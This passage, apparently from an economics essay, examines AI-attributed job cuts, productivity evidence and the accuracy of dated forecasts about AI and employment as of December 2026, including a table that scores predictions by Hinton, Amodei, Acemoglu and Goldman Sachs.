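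Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* notes that employers had hardly cited AI in the three months before November. November's count was more than 16 times October's. An announcement can also cover cuts that will take years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The change in which employers cite AI may matter more than the total. In November those employers included consumer-goods makers and insurers, and the insurance industry announced more cuts than in any month on record. If that continues, the effects will have spread well beyond technology companies.

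Employers' stated reasons for layoffs deserve some suspicion. Brookings points out that blaming AI is less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people. Other employers cut staff to pay for AI, which affects jobs but doesn't mean that a model now does the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is whether the employer's plan names the work that AI changes. Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because firms that quietly leave vacancies unfilled don't announce it.

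Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 AI-related job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters, a human-resources publication. Its October figure of 1,200 is almost the same as the one implied by Challenger's data. The two counts probably rely on many of the same announcements, so Goldman's can't be relied on as independent confirmation.

People Matters also reports an OECD survey in which employers that use AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. About 11% had reduced their workforce in the past year, and only a fraction of those cited AI as a major reason. Where AI had led to cuts, nearly half of employers said younger workers were affected more, and 9% said older or more experienced workers were. This finding agrees with the ADP data on who is most at risk, although it concerns cuts rather than hiring.

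### Output and productivity

If AI were already doing a lot of work, the economy should produce more per hour worked. Experiments find gains on particular tasks. In one study that SIEPR reviews, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less-skilled staff, but did not help the most skilled.

AI helps novices most, yet firms hire fewer of them. Both can be true because if 100 novices each resolve 30% more problems an hour, 77 can handle the same number of customers. An experiment on people who already have the job measures their productivity gain but can't detect the fall in hiring.

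AI can also make results worse. When researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the weaker ones had lower revenue and profit than similar businesses without it, because they followed generic advice that did not suit them.

As a rough estimate, if AI assists 6% of work hours and makes those hours 15% more productive, total output rises by about 0.9%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. American productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so a gain of this size would not clearly break the trend. The gain could also be smaller, since SIEPR points out that measured productivity can fall at first, while firms divert staff and money to reorganising.

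Ordinary productivity growth today is therefore compatible with almost any forecast for 2030. The gain of 1.5 percentage points a year that Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 would be much easier to detect, but it would still take several years to distinguish from a good spell with other causes. It would also require AI to do much more of the economy's work than it does now.

AI's effect on total output is easier to see in spending than in productivity. Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI-related shares raised consumer spending over the past year, adding about 0.25% to GDP, according to IBTimes UK. The bank's chief economist expects the boost from investment in AI to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. This growth comes from building AI and from rising share prices, so it is weak evidence of whether AI makes other work more productive.

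### Scoring the forecasts about work

Few dated forecasts about work have reached their deadline. The table also includes the five-year limits set at the start for expectations of sudden, broad change after GPT-3 or GPT-4.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton (2016): radiologists outperformed within five years, so stop training them | 2021 | Wrong about the jobs |
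| Sudden, broad change after GPT-3 | 2025 | Did not happen |
| An Anthropic researcher (2025): a drop in white-collar workers very likely within two years | 2027 | Numbers are down, but the fall began in 2023 |
| Aschenbrenner: models that can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: a world in 2027 much like that of 2025 | End of 2027 | On course, as far as total employment goes |
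| Sudden, broad change after GPT-4 | March 2028 | Open, with little sign of it outside junior hiring |
| Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% and half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2030 | Open, and far off |
| Acemoglu: net job losses below 2–4% | Mid-2031 | On course |
| Goldman Sachs: up to 15 million workers displaced | About 2036 | Needs a much faster pace |

The slow forecasts look more accurate so far, but a forecast of little change in the first year or two is usually right. If net losses continue at Goldman's current estimate of 16,000 a month, AI would eliminate fewer than a million American jobs in five years, or about 0.6% of the workforce, which is well within Acemoglu's range. Goldman's own forecast of 15 million displaced workers requires an average of 125,000 a month for ten years, five times the number it estimates AI is replacing now. To reach that average, displacement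 would have to rise steeply, or a recession would have to bring much of it forward.

Amodei's forecast has almost three and a half years left. Unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). To reach 10% by May 2030 at a steady pace, it would have to be about 6% at the end of 2027 and nearly 8% at the end of 2028. But unemployment seldom rises steadily. In the financial crisis, it went from 5% to 10% in just under two years. At that speed, it could start rising as late as the spring of 2028 and still reach 10% by May 2030, so low unemployment next year would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

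The other half of his forecast, about entry-level jobs, should be testable sooner. The shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations grew by 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, less than the half he forecast even if AI caused all of it. For Amodei to be right, the shortfall would have to grow nearly twice as fast from now on and appear clearly in national surveys as well as in ADP's data. If it were below 25% at the end of 2027, his forecast could come true only if entry-level jobs collapsed abruptly in the last two and a half years.

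JP Morgan's figure of 24 million knowledge workers at risk worldwide within five years is an illustration, not a forecast, so it can't be scored in this way. It assumes that half of companies' spending on AI goes towards replacing jobs and that AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces. If two thirds of the losses fell in the United States, about 2% of American jobs would disappear each year, more than four times the pace at which manufacturing lost jobs in the 2000s. Losses on that scale would show up in the monthly employment figures within a year.
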